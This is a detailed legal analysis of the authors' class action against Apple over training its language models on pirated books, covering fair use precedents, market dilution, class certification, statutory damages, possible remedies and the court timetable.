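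The evidence in *Kadrey* suggests why the market for book licences was slow to develop. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that most publishers didn't hold the rights it needed, because individual authors had kept them. Only one publisher gave Meta a pricing proposal. Meta dropped the effort after confirming that LibGen had most of the books certain publishers could have licensed. Chhabria expected publishers and authors to sort out the rights fairly quickly if developers had no free alternative.

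Even so, he refused to count the lost licence fees. Anyone who relies on fair use has copied without paying for a licence, so if the missing payment counted as market harm, the copyright owner would win the fourth factor in every case, even when the use was fair. A court can't know whether Apple owed a fee until it has decided whether the copying was fair, so using the fee to make that decision is circular. Judge Alsup also refused to count them in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

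Chhabria relied on *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), a Ninth Circuit decision that binds Judge Gonzalez Rogers too. He read it as barring claims for lost fees when the copier's purpose is transformative. On that reading, the authors may still be able to claim lost fees if Apple's purpose wasn't transformative. In *Texaco*, the case about an oil company's photocopied journal articles, the appeals court found that the copying wasn't transformative and counted lost licence fees. It did so partly because the Copyright Clearance Center already offered a convenient way to pay.

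Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the Third Circuit counted harm to two markets in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. One was legal research, where ROSS competed directly with Westlaw, and the other was the developing market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. The court also thought the use was barely transformative. According to National Law Review, it is an open question whether lost licence fees would count against a highly transformative generative model.

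The licensing evidence alone is therefore unlikely to defeat Apple's defence of training. It would strengthen the authors' case if they had already persuaded the judge that a particular use wasn't transformative. They may have the best chance of showing that for the classifiers Apple used to filter web pages, since classifiers don't produce new text.

The authors also make a simpler complaint that Apple didn't pay even the ordinary price of a book. Alsup counted lost sales of this kind against Anthropic's pirated library. Chhabria thought a few lost sales to AI developers couldn't outweigh a use as transformative as training.

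### Why Chhabria thought dilution could win

Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of AI-written books lower demand for human-written ones, even if none of them copies anyone's text. Chhabria predicted that plaintiffs would often win cases like this with it, and he based his argument on copyright's purpose of giving people a reason to create. He reasoned that a human author loses a sale to a substitute when a reader buys a romance novel written by a model instead. Courts have rarely had to consider such indirect competition because a single similar book does little damage, but a language model can produce millions of them in a tiny fraction of the time people need.

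He expected some works to be hurt more than others. Readers who want Agatha Christie would still buy her books, he thought, but AI-written mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought typical romance and spy novels were vulnerable, and gardening guides and news articles perhaps more so. He was less sure about memoirs, because people choose a memoir for its author. These differences also give Apple an argument against a class action.

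Meta replied that an AI-written book should count as harm only if it infringes. This is a serious objection, because copyright protects an author's words, and a person who has read a thousand romance novels is free to write another. Meta relied on *Sega* and *Sony v. Connectix*, where the copiers won even though they built rival products. Chhabria distinguished those cases because the rival products didn't benefit from the creative elements of what the companies had copied. Language models write better because they trained on other people's creative work, so in his view the competition wasn't legitimate in the same sense.

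Two days earlier, in *Bartz*, Alsup had dismissed the worry about competing works as no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

### Why the authors suing Meta lost

The thirteen authors had barely raised the dilution theory. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books, at least in the short period that followed. The authors answered mainly that this was beside the point, because they were relying on reproduction and licence fees. One of their experts had briefly discussed reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon, but Chhabria found that this left four questions open:

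1. Can Llama itself write such books, or will it soon be able to?
2. Do the AI-written books compete with the plaintiffs' own books?
3. How many sales do they take?
4. How much greater is the threat than it would be if developers couldn't train on copyrighted books?

The last and hardest question is how much of the harm comes from the copying itself. Chhabria compared the present market with one in which language models exist but haven't trained on copyrighted books. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might also flood the market, and that harm would not come from copying the authors' work. He saw plenty of evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts, so he expected the copying to make a real difference, but the authors had offered nothing to show its size.

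Meta had the burden of proof, and Chhabria accepted that it hadn't conclusively ruled out future harm. But Meta had presented evidence, and the authors had countered it with speculation. Chhabria wrote that the market factor would have gone to a jury if the authors had offered any evidence of dilution that jurors could have used in their favour.

His ruling binds only those thirteen authors. Because Meta won, his prediction that dilution arguments will often succeed wasn't necessary to the result, so other judges can treat it as one judge's opinion. The Third Circuit didn't address dilution in *ROSS*. According to Mondaq, courts still have to decide whether a model's ability to produce vast numbers of competing works counts as market harm.

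### What else *Kadrey* means for Apple

Apple quotes *Kadrey* in its answer, but much of the decision is unhelpful to it. Chhabria held that the *Sega* line of cases, which Apple needs for its intermediate-copying defence, doesn't apply to language models. Meta had said that its models merely learn statistics about word order, word choice and grammar, and he answered that those are how writers express their ideas. He distinguished Google's book search because it would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas a model needs good writing to learn from. But he made this point under the second factor, which he said rarely carries much weight.

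He also gave Meta little credit for letting people download Llama for free. Meta had developed it for commercial reasons and expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Apple would have to show that OpenELM was more than a free product of a profitable company, although nothing public suggests that Apple expected it to earn money.

Chhabria's ruling helps Apple most on piracy. Alsup had treated downloading as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria agreed that downloading and training are different uses, but held that a court must judge the download in light of its ultimate purpose. He considered Meta's downloading transformative too, because Meta did it to train Llama. He added that downloading could still count against a company if it benefited the shadow libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, because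 the libraries help other people get books without paying. The authors suing Meta had no evidence that its downloads had benefited the libraries.

If Apple's copy of Books3 came from Together's server, the download would have done little to help any pirate site. Downloading books directly from LibGen might have helped that site more.

Apple would therefore like Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who can draw on both rulings, to follow Chhabria on pirated downloads and Alsup on dilution. The authors would like her to do the reverse.

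### What the authors suing Apple can show

In September 2025 Hendrix and Roberson alleged market dilution, which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had made the mistake of leaving out of their complaint. They said text written with Apple Intelligence would compete with their books and shrink their share of royalty pools. As examples, they said scammers on Amazon and similar stores were already selling AI-generated biographies of authors, often rehashed from the authors' own autobiographical works, and "companion books" that summarise a novel in order to confuse its buyers.

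These examples show that AI-written books are on sale, but not that they take many sales from novels. A reader who buys a summary by mistake may still want the novel, and selling summaries this way depends more on a misleading listing than on good writing. The examples also don't show that anyone used an Apple model.

By February 2026 the authors had better material. Judging by Apple's answer, they cited *The New Fabio Is Claude*, a New York Times article about AI and romance novels, and *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a working paper by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam about a marketplace for creative goods. The article is relevant to Chhabria's prediction about romance, and one of the plaintiffs, Eboni McKinnon, writes romance novels. But Claude is Anthropic's model, so the article answers his question about whether such AI-written books exist, but not whether the defendant's model can write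 them. To use the working paper, the authors' experts would have to explain how closely that marketplace resembles the market for novels.

Sales data would be much more persuasive. The authors' experts could check whether sales of human-written books fell further in genres that received many AI-written titles than in genres that received few. They could also ask readers to choose between human and AI-written stories, with and without labels, since Chhabria suspected that people care more about who wrote a novel than who wrote a news article. Meta's expert found no effect on sales soon after the release of one model, but that doesn't rule out a gradual decline as models improve and more people publish with them.

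Apple's own records may show whether the authors' books made its models better writers. Developers often train small models on different mixtures of data to decide what to include. If Apple trained one version with books and another without, the results would show how much the books helped. The effect on OpenELM may have been slight, because books were such a small part of its training data. If Apple insists that it needed whole books to build a good model, it will be easier for the authors to argue that their work improved a competitor.

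### Would writing tools on a phone compete with novels?

Apple can argue that people use its models differently from a chatbot. Much of Apple Intelligence's writing help involves editing the user's own text, such as correcting an email, changing its tone or shortening it, which doesn't replace reading a novel. The authors allege a broader threat, that Apple's models could replace the kinds of writing people hire authors to produce. That is more plausible for short commercial pieces than for novels.

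Length is another obstacle for the early models. OpenELM trained on passages far shorter than a book. The longest passages used for AFM-server were only about a quarter the length of an average Books3 title, and the longest for the second generation were about half. Someone could still produce a novel by asking for one scene at a time, but anyone who wants to sell AI-written novels can use far more capable models than the one in a phone. Chhabria noted that a developer could configure a model so that it can't produce book-length text.

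The authors' best answer is that courts applying the fourth factor consider both the damage one company has done and what would happen if that sort of conduct became widespread. The result depends heavily on how the judge describes Apple's conduct. If the judge describes it as training language models on books without permission, the widespread conduct would include training the chatbots that people already use to write novels. If the judge describes it more narrowly, as training small models to tidy up messages, the market for fiction might be unharmed even if a thousand companies did the same. Chhabria quoted the test about widespread conduct but still wanted evidence about Llama itself, so the authors can't safely rely on the broader description alone.

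Apple's position has also become harder to defend as its products have changed. Apple lets outside developers build apps on its models, and the authors named one, Lil Artist, in their February complaint. An app that generates stories would compete with books more directly than a spelling tool does, even if Apple never offered story generation itself. The new Siri, which runs on the 2026 models, may also make Apple's products more like a general chatbot. The authors' dilution argument would be strongest against the 2026 models, but there is much less public evidence that Apple trained those models on pirated books.

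## Who could be in the class and what Apple could owe

If the four named plaintiffs sued only for themselves, over one book each, a jury could award them at most $600,000 in statutory damages. Apple could owe far more if the court lets those four represent thousands of other copyright owners.

### The class the authors propose

In their *Class Action Complaint*, Hendrix and Roberson proposed a class of all people and organisations domiciled in the United States that own a registered US copyright in any work Apple used in one of the four ways they allege. These range from training OpenELM to keeping the data for future models. The class period starts no later than 5 September 2022, three years before they sued. They excluded Apple, its affiliates and staff, government bodies, and the judges and their staff and families. Keller Rohrback describes a similar group in its outline of the November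 2026 complaint, so the definition may not have changed much.

The 2025 wording covers far more than novelists. "Any work" includes newspaper articles, and one of the four uses is keeping everything Apple gathered, including the pages Applebot copied. A newspaper with registered articles could therefore belong to the class. The authors will probably have to narrow the definition to books, because a judge is unlikely to certify a class that includes much of the commercial web.

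The definition excludes a novelist who lives in London, even if the novel is registered in the US, but it might include an American publisher that owns the US rights to the same novel.

Hendrix and Roberson suggested finding class members with tools that search RedPajama for web domains. Those tools might help a newspaper but not a novelist, whose book reached RedPajama in a file unconnected to the author's website. They also suggested analysing the data Apple trained on, which is a much better method.

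### The tests for certification

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the tests. For a class that seeks money, the authors have to pass all six:

| Test | What the authors must show | How it applies here |
|---|---|---|
| Numerosity | There are too many owners to join one by one | Easy, since the authors estimate more than several thousand |
| Commonality | At least one important question has the same answer for everyone | Whether Apple copied RedPajama's "Books" file |
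| Typicality | The named plaintiffs' claims resemble everyone else's | An author in Books3 may not be typical of one whose book Apple only scanned |
| Adequacy | The plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent everyone fairly | Authors and publishers may disagree over who owns a book |
| Predominance | Shared questions outweigh individual ones | The main dispute |
| Superiority | A class action works better than separate suits | Few authors could afford to sue Apple over one book |

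In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs at this stage must prove they meet the tests, not just allege that they do. The 2025 complaint offers little on predominance beyond a list of shared questions and the statement that Apple acted the same way towards everyone. That statement belongs under another part of the rule, which covers classes seeking an injunction.

Hendrix and Roberson also asked for an injunction class. It doesn't have to pass the predominance test, but under *Dukes* its members can't use it to collect individual damages. So even if the court rejects the damages class, the authors could still ask it to order Apple to stop, on behalf of everyone in the injunction class.

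Susman Godfrey, one of the two firms leading the case, represented the authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. When it applied to lead this case, it told the court that no competing team had won class certification, defeated a fair use defence at summary judgment or reached a settlement in a generative-AI case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple AI Copyright Case Has Firms Vying to Lead Class Counsel*. The firm was arguing for its own appointment, but its experience is relevant because the class order in *Bartz* is the closest model for this case.

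### Why Judge Alsup left Books3 out of the Anthropic class

Judge Alsup certified a class in *Bartz* in the summer of 2025, after refusing to excuse Anthropic's pirated library. Mondaq's *What You Need To Know About The Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* explains that the class covered books Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup limited it to books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. The owner also had to have registered the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

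The authors in *Bartz* wanted the class to cover Books3 too. Alsup refused, mainly because he thought that identifying its books and their owners would cause too many problems. The LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror collections came with catalogues that gave details such as the title, author and ISBN, so experts could match the files to copyright records, but Books3 had no comparable catalogue. Alsup did not hold that Anthropic was entitled to copy Books3.

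The authors' best-documented accusation against Apple concerns the collection that Alsup wouldn't certify. They have shown the public almost no evidence about LibGen, the collection he did certify. If their sealed complaint lists files that Apple downloaded from LibGen, they could ask for a class very much like the one in *Bartz*, but at least one named plaintiff would need a book on that list.

They also have a reasonable answer on Books3. Its files contain the books' text, often including the copyright page, where publishers print the ISBN. The journalist Alex Reisner used those numbers to identify about 183,000 of the titles for The Atlantic in 2023. If one journalist could identify roughly nine-tenths of the collection, a well-funded team of experts should be able to do at least as well. Judge Gonzalez Rogers is also free to depart from Alsup's class order, as she is from his fair use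 ruling.

### Apple's objections and the authors' likely answers

Apple argues that the court would have to examine ownership, registration, licences, market harm and damages book by book. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

**Ownership** of a book's copyright can be hard to establish. A novelist may have sold the rights to a publisher, recovered them when the book went out of print and then sold them again. Co-authors and heirs may also have claims. The authors suing Apple can propose notifying everyone with a possible interest in a book and letting them work out their shares. Someone who has transferred a copyright in return for royalties can usually sue too, so many authors would qualify alongside their publishers.

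On 27 October 2026, more than a year after the *Bartz* settlement, the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the court that the process for resolving competing claims was confusing, buggy and tilted towards publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). The association isn't a party to the case, and its claims are allegations. Even if it is right, the dispute is about how to divide the money, and Apple would owe the same amount for a book however the author and publisher share it.

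Registration is easier to check because the Copyright Office keeps public records. Apple's challenge to the registrations' validity could in theory require a hearing for each book. But the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that an honest mistake of fact or law in an application doesn't invalidate the registration, so the authors can reasonably expect few serious challenges.

Apple is in a weak position on licences because it could compare its own contracts with a list of books. The authors could then drop any title a licence covers. The dates would also matter, because a licence Apple signed in 2025 doesn't necessarily excuse a copy it made in 2023.

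If the authors argue that AI-written books dilute the market for their own, Apple's best objection to a class is that the harm differs from book to book. Judge Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey v. Meta* that AI-written books may hurt an unknown romance novelist much more than a famous one. The authors could answer with evidence about whole genres, or concentrate on the pirated downloads, since Judge Alsup needed no book-by-book evidence to reject fair use for Anthropic's pirated library. The objection may also matter less by the time the two sides argue about the class, because they have proposed that the judge decide fair use first, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

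Actual losses also vary from book to book, but statutory damages largely avoid that problem. Congress created them partly because copyright owners often can't prove what they lost. Apple can still argue that the award for a bestseller should differ from the award for a little-known book. The authors can reply that Apple copied both in a single file, for the same reason and with the same knowledge, and ask for the same amount for each book.

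### How much Apple could owe for each book

Section 504 of the Copyright Act allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A jury chooses the amount within those limits. The minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, but a copyright notice in the published book usually rules out this reduction.

The award is per work, not per copy. If Apple used one novel for OpenELM, used it again for the Foundation Models and then kept it for years, the owner would still get a single award. Pleading the uses separately gives the authors more chances to win, and perhaps stronger evidence of wilfulness, but it doesn't multiply the damages.

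A company infringes wilfully if it knows that it is infringing or recklessly ignores the risk. Someone at Apple may have known that a book came from a pirate site and still believed that fair use allowed the copying. That belief was easier to hold in 2023, when no court had ruled on training with books, and two judges have since found such training to be fair use. The authors' best evidence would be messages showing that employees knew about the piracy, raised the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Using a dataset with books in it proves much less on its own.

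A finding of wilfulness raises only the maximum. The jury could still award $750 a book.

Under Section 412, an owner who registered a book only after the infringement began can't get statutory damages or lawyers' fees, unless the registration came within three months of publication. Suppose Apple copied RedPajama in June 2023. An author who published and registered a novel in 2015 could claim statutory damages, but one who published in 2015 and registered in 2024 could claim only actual losses and any profits Apple made from the infringement, which might be very little for one book in a huge dataset.

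The alleged second copy of Books3, in The Pile, could limit what some authors recover. The Ninth Circuit held in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008) that a continuing series of similar infringements counts as one infringement that starts with the first act. If Apple downloaded The Pile in 2021, an author who registered late, in 2022, might lose statutory damages for the RedPajama copy as well.

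### A worked example with Books3

Books3 contains 196,640 books. The first row of this table is an upper bound for this dataset, calculated as if every book qualifies. The $3,000 column uses the approximate payment per book in the Anthropic settlement.

| Share that qualifies | Books | At $750 | At $3,000 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 196,640 | $147 million | $590 million | $5.9 billion | $29.5 billion |
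| Half | 98,320 | $74 million | $295 million | $2.9 billion | $14.7 billion |
| A quarter | 49,160 | $37 million | $147 million | $1.5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 7% | 13,765 | $10 million | $41 million | $413 million | $2.1 billion |

The top row can't be right, because some books have foreign owners outside the proposed class, others lack a timely registration, and a few files are probably duplicates or impossible to identify.

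The 7% in the last row comes from *Bartz*, where Anthropic downloaded about seven million files from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, but only about 482,000 works made the final settlement list. The share for Books3 is probably higher, because LibGen has many duplicates and foreign-language books, whereas EleutherAI included Books3 in a dataset meant to be mainly in English. Nobody has published a count of the Books3 titles with timely registrations, so the real share could be well above or below a quarter.

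Apple could easily pay most of these sums. Hendrix and Roberson's complaint cites revenue of $124.3 billion in a single quarter, so $590 million is about ten hours of revenue. Apple would owe $29.5 billion, about three weeks of revenue, only if a jury awarded the maximum for every book. A judge might then reduce the total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about unwanted phone calls, the Ninth Circuit held that statutory damages can be so large in total that they violate the constitutional right to due process.

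The table covers only Books3. If the authors prove that Apple also downloaded a large part of LibGen, the number of books could be several times greater. If the list were as long as the one in *Bartz*, Apple would owe about $1.4 billion at $3,000 a book. Scanned books could add to that amount, but only if the judge disagrees with Alsup about scanning.

### What the Anthropic settlement is worth as a guide

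In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. At the time, Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) put the number of books at 465,000 and called the proposed settlement the largest in US copyright history. The final list has about 482,000 works, so the fund comes to roughly $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. Authors often have to share that with a publisher. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times.

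In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. It kept any claims over the output of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic didn't receive a licence for future training, as Mondaq notes. The deal released only Anthropic, so an author who took the money can still claim against Apple for the same book.

A settlement is a bargain between two parties, so it doesn't decide any legal question or bind Apple or Judge Gonzalez Rogers. The rules of evidence would generally stop the authors from using the $3,000 figure to prove to a jury what their own claims are worth. But lawyers on both sides will have the number in mind when they negotiate.

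Apple has good reasons to offer less. Anthropic settled after a judge had certified a class and refused to treat its pirated library as fair use, with a trial set for December 2025. Even the minimum of $750 a book would have cost it about $360 million, and the maximum would have been more than $70 billion, enough to ruin a young company. Apple faces no certified class and no ruling against it, and it can afford to keep fighting. It can also point out that the Anthropic settlement paid nothing for books that appeared only in Books3.

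The authors can argue that $3,000 is too low. More than 100 writers left the *Bartz* class and sued Anthropic themselves in June 2026 over nearly 500 works, according to their lawyers' press release, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (EIN Presswire, 2026). They want up to $150,000 per work, or about $75 million, compared with roughly $1.5 million under the settlement, but they haven't won anything yet. If the judge rejects Apple's fair use defence for pirated downloads and certifies a class, $3,000 a book would start to look like a natural opening figure in settlement talks.

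### Whether a court would destroy Apple's models

The authors also want an injunction and the destruction of infringing models and stored books. Winning the case wouldn't automatically get them an injunction. Courts apply the test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, to copyright cases too. The authors would have to show that they face irreparable harm and that money isn't enough, and the judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

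Section 503(b) also lets the judge decide whether to order, as part of a final judgment, the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them.

The destruction of the stored books would be easier to obtain than the destruction of the models. If the judge holds that Apple had no right to download or keep pirated files, Apple would have little reason to object to deleting them, and doing so would cost it almost nothing. Anthropic agreed in its settlement to destroy its pirated files but kept its models.

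Destroying a model is much harder to justify. If training was fair use, the model isn't an infringing product, even if Apple should have paid for the books. If it wasn't, the authors would still have to show that the model contains copies of their books or can be used to reproduce them, which would be hard with Apple's smaller models.

Practical considerations also favour Apple. Books were a very small part of the data for OpenELM, and probably for the first Foundation Models, so destroying a whole model would be a disproportionate punishment. People have already downloaded OpenELM, and an order against Apple wouldn't remove their copies. Apple will probably have replaced the 2024 models on its devices by the time of a final judgment, in which case an order to destroy them would be easy to obey but do little for the authors.

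An order to destroy a model that Apple still sells would do far more damage, so a judge would probably consider milder remedies first. Apple could be ordered to pay for the past copying, delete the pirated files and leave those books out of future training. The judge could also give Apple time to train a replacement. The authors would have the strongest case for destruction if Apple had knowingly trained a current model on pirated books and that model could reproduce long passages from them. Until they can show that, the demand helps them most as pressure in settlement talks.

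## The court timetable and other suits over Apple's training data

The authors are unlikely to get a ruling on fair use before December 2027, more than two years after they first sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is hearing the case in Oakland, has pushed for an early decision on fair use, and both sides have agreed to argue it before class certification.

### Choosing the authors' lawyers

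When Gonzalez Rogers merged the three original suits in November 2025, three groups of lawyers wanted to lead the combined case. Lead counsel in a class action decide what to plead, what to demand from the other side and when to negotiate.

Bloomberg Government reported each group's arguments. Susman Godfrey, Keller Rohrback and Butterick Law, who had filed the Hendrix suit, relied on Susman's record against OpenAI and Anthropic. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy and Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, who represented Tasha Alexander, said they had written the strongest complaint. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, for the two professors, proposed one lead firm from each suit. It also said only its complaint treated every unauthorised copy, and every use Apple made of it, as a separate infringement. That was a weak argument, because Hendrix and Roberson had also pleaded several uses separately, and an owner gets only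 one statutory award per work anyway.

The judge, who sits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, heard the candidates on 27 January 2026 and three days later appointed William Dreher of Keller Rohrback and Rohit Nath of Susman Godfrey as lead lawyers. She wrote in her order that lawyers in this type of case generally ask for too broad a leadership team. The appointments are personal, so a colleague can't take over either man's lead role in court without her approval.

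The appointments also last only a year. To stay on after 31 January 2027, Dreher and Nath must each apply by 25 December 2026, the last Friday of the month. They have to account for their time and spending and disclose any litigation funding, which is money from outside investors who usually take a share of the winnings. The judge could in theory change the authors' lawyers halfway through discovery, but that would delay the authors, who have little time to spare.

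### What the two sides are fighting over in discovery

Gonzalez Rogers referred discovery to Magistrate Judge Ajay Krishnan, according to Keller Rohrback. He deals with disputes over what each side must hand over, and she decides fair use and class certification.

The authors requested documents on 29 April 2026. They told the court in the *Joint Statement Regarding Updated Proposed Case Schedule* that Apple had produced none by 22 June. An eight-week delay is not unusual in a case this size, but the authors depend on Apple's records far more than Apple depends on theirs.

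The authors said they would seek evidence about where Apple got its books, the market for licensing training data, whether any infringement was wilful, and Apple's source code. The code could be especially useful as evidence about the Foundation Models, because the authors have so far had to infer that Apple used Books3 to train them. Programs that load training data normally specify which files to read, so the right version of the code could show whether Apple did.

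Evidence of wilfulness may be harder to get, because employees who worry about copyright tend to write to the company's lawyers, and Apple can generally withhold legal advice. But if Apple argues that it acted in good faith because its lawyers approved the copying, it would normally have to disclose their advice.

The authors wanted Apple to hand over most of the documents by 15 October 2026. Apple opposed a deadline and said it expected to be substantially finished by 10 December 2027 under its own schedule. The year should probably be 2026, because Apple wanted fact discovery on the four authors' claims to end in March 2027. Apple had probably begun producing documents by November, since the authors' new complaint names Project Borders.

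### Fair use before the class

A court often certifies a class before it rules on the merits, so that the ruling binds every member whichever side wins. If it rules on the merits first, other authors can wait for the result, then join the class if the named plaintiffs win or bring their own suits if the plaintiffs lose. Lawyers call this *one-way intervention*, and a defendant can object to it.

In the *Joint Statement Regarding Proposed Case Schedule* of April 2026, the authors said they would accept summary judgment before certification only if Apple gave up that objection. Apple expressly did so, as Meta had in *Kadrey*.

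Apple gives up some protection from other owners' claims. If it wins on fair use, the judgment will bind only four copyright owners, and thousands of others could still sue. If it loses, those others can join a class knowing that Apple's main defence has already failed.

In return, Apple gets a chance to end the case while it faces at most $600,000 in statutory damages, so it has little reason to settle early. A win would also discourage other authors from suing, even if it didn't bind them. Apple cited the Google Books litigation, in which an appeals court sent the case back in 2013 for a ruling on fair use before deciding whether the suit could proceed as a class action. Google won on fair use, so the class question no longer mattered.

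If the judge had ruled on class certification first, a later win for Apple would have ended the claims of every owner in the class who had not opted out. But certifying a class would also have left Apple facing possible damages of billions of dollars while fair use was still undecided.

Waiting hurts the authors mainly by reducing their bargaining power. Anthropic settled only after losing on certification and on fair use for its pirated library. The authors suing Apple will have to win those two rulings one after the other, possibly many months apart. But waiting also spares them the risk of losing on behalf of thousands of people who never chose to sue. Those people don't have to file their own suits to meet a deadline, because under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), a class action generally pauses the time limit for everyone in the proposed class until the court decides whether to certify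 it.

The two sides still disagreed in April about when to address class certification. The authors wanted to file their certification motion on 30 March 2028, even if the judge had not yet ruled on fair use. Apple wanted no date set until she had ruled.

On 3 June Gonzalez Rogers told them to consider whether they could file earlier motions on "the core issue of fair use", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez-Rogers ask parties in Hendrix v. Apple for schedule* (2026). Both sides then proposed a hearing in October 2027:

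| Step | Joint plan, April 2026 | Authors, June 2026 | Apple, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact discovery ends | 4 June 2027 | 4 June 2027 | 26 March 2027, for the four authors' claims only |
| Expert discovery ends | 27 October 2027 | 1 October 2027, except on damages and the class | 28 June 2027, except on damages and the class |
| Summary judgment motions due | 3 December 2027 | 14 July 2027 | 28 July 2027 |
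| Last summary judgment brief due | 11 February 2028 | 8 October 2027 | 24 September 2027 |
| Hearing | No date proposed | 27 October 2027 | 26 October 2027 |

The authors saved time by overlapping the motions with the exchange of expert reports. Apple objected that it would have to file its motion before learning what the authors' experts thought. The objection is fair, because proving or disproving market harm depends heavily on expert evidence, and a judge can grant summary judgment only if she knows which facts are genuinely in dispute.

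Apple wanted to split discovery in two to save time. It would first hand over material on the four authors' books and its own defences, and postpone anything that only the wider class needed. It pointed out that the February complaint proposed a class of owners of "any work", which could include paintings, photographs and songs. The authors answered that the case is mainly about books, and that lawyers would waste months arguing over which documents belonged in which half.

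The disagreement is fairly narrow. Apple accepted that nearly all the evidence on the four authors' claims would also bear on class certification, and said it would produce that evidence in the first stage. The authors could remove much of the remaining dispute by limiting the class to books.

The difficult material concerns Apple's collection as a whole. A complete list of the files Apple took from LibGen, for example, would help identify class members, but it might also show that Apple was building a general library, the fact that defeated part of Anthropic's defence. The authors cited the Anthropic ruling to explain why they needed full discovery before any decision on fair use. If Apple could withhold everything except records of four novels, the authors would have trouble making the same argument.

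### The schedule in force

Fact discovery now closes on 30 April 2027, halfway between the dates the two sides proposed in June. The judge will hear dispositive motions, which can end all or part of a case without a trial, on 3 December 2027. That is more than five weeks later than either side had suggested.

The judge has not set a trial date. If the authors defeat Apple's fair use defence, they will still have to get a class certified and notify its members, so a class trial before late 2028 looks unlikely.

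The November 2026 complaint may make these dates hard to meet. The authors filed it with less than six months of fact discovery left, and it covers a scanning programme that may involve different employees and suppliers from those involved in the 2024 models. Either side could ask for more time.

Apple has not publicly answered the new complaint. A defendant ordinarily has 14 days to respond to an amended complaint, so Apple's response would have been due about 16 November. The parties or the judge can extend that deadline, and Apple may have filed its response under seal. In the latest reported development, Entangled Text wrote on 5 December that Apple had asked to keep the number of scanned books secret. Apple could ask the judge to dismiss the scanning claim based on Alsup's ruling, but she would probably first want evidence of what Apple did with the paper books and the scans.

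Other courts will probably rule on similar questions before December 2027. In the authors' case against OpenAI and Microsoft over books, both sides have finished their summary judgment briefs, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). The New York court still has to hold a hearing. Its decision won't bind Gonzalez Rogers, but it could be much more relevant than a ruling on news articles because it will concern books and a generative model.

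### Owners who want to sue Apple alone

The publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books sued Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Perplexity and Nvidia on 17 March 2026. According to Publishers Weekly's *New Lawsuit Links AI Copyright Infringement to a Single Act*, the publisher traces the industry's copying to an OpenAI employee who allegedly downloaded books from LibGen in 2018, and argues that the other developers followed that example.

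The publisher makes much the same claim as the authors, direct infringement by training on pirated books. The main difference is that it sued only for itself. Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) reported that the publisher had opted out of the Anthropic settlement. It has hundreds of books, so a suit can be worthwhile without a class. If the infringement was wilful, every hundred books that qualify for statutory damages could bring up to $15 million.

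Judge Chhabria split the suit because the publisher had improperly joined claims against separate companies, and he kept the claim against Meta. By 7 May the publisher had refiled against Anthropic but not Apple, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Chicken Soup for the Soul refiles lawsuit v. Anthropic after dismissal* (2026).

John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and other writers who had left the Anthropic settlement had the same problem when they sued six companies together. Apple and the other defendants asked the court to separate the claims (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *NVIDIA, Apple join other defendants in filing motions to sever*, 2026). On 8 June Judge P. Casey Pitts agreed, holding that the companies' alleged use of the same library of pirated books was not enough to put them in one lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic, Nvidia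 Sway Judge to Split Authors’ AI Copyright Suit*, 2026). The case continues against Anthropic, and the writers have to pursue Apple separately (Berg, *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*, 2026).

These rulings concern which companies an owner can sue together, so they don't weaken the claims against Apple. Apple has said that if either group sues it again, it will ask for the new case to go to Gonzalez Rogers, so that she can decide fair use for those owners and the four authors at the same time. She would then have more books to consider and could see new evidence of market harm, since an inspirational anthology competes with AI-written text differently from a horror novel. If Apple won, the result would also bind more owners.

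### The YouTube creators' class action

Ted Entertainment, the company behind the h3h3 Productions channel, and the owners of two golf channels brought a class action against Apple in April 2026. Their suit concerns videos rather than books, and they make a different legal claim, that Apple broke section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work.

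YouTube lets anyone watch a video but tries to stop viewers from getting the underlying file. Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* says that YouTube scrambles part of the file's address and that its own player unscrambles it. The player then receives the video in pieces through temporary links, and YouTube can block a computer that requests too many. The creators allege that Apple downloaded videos with automated programs and kept changing its IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers online, to avoid being blocked.

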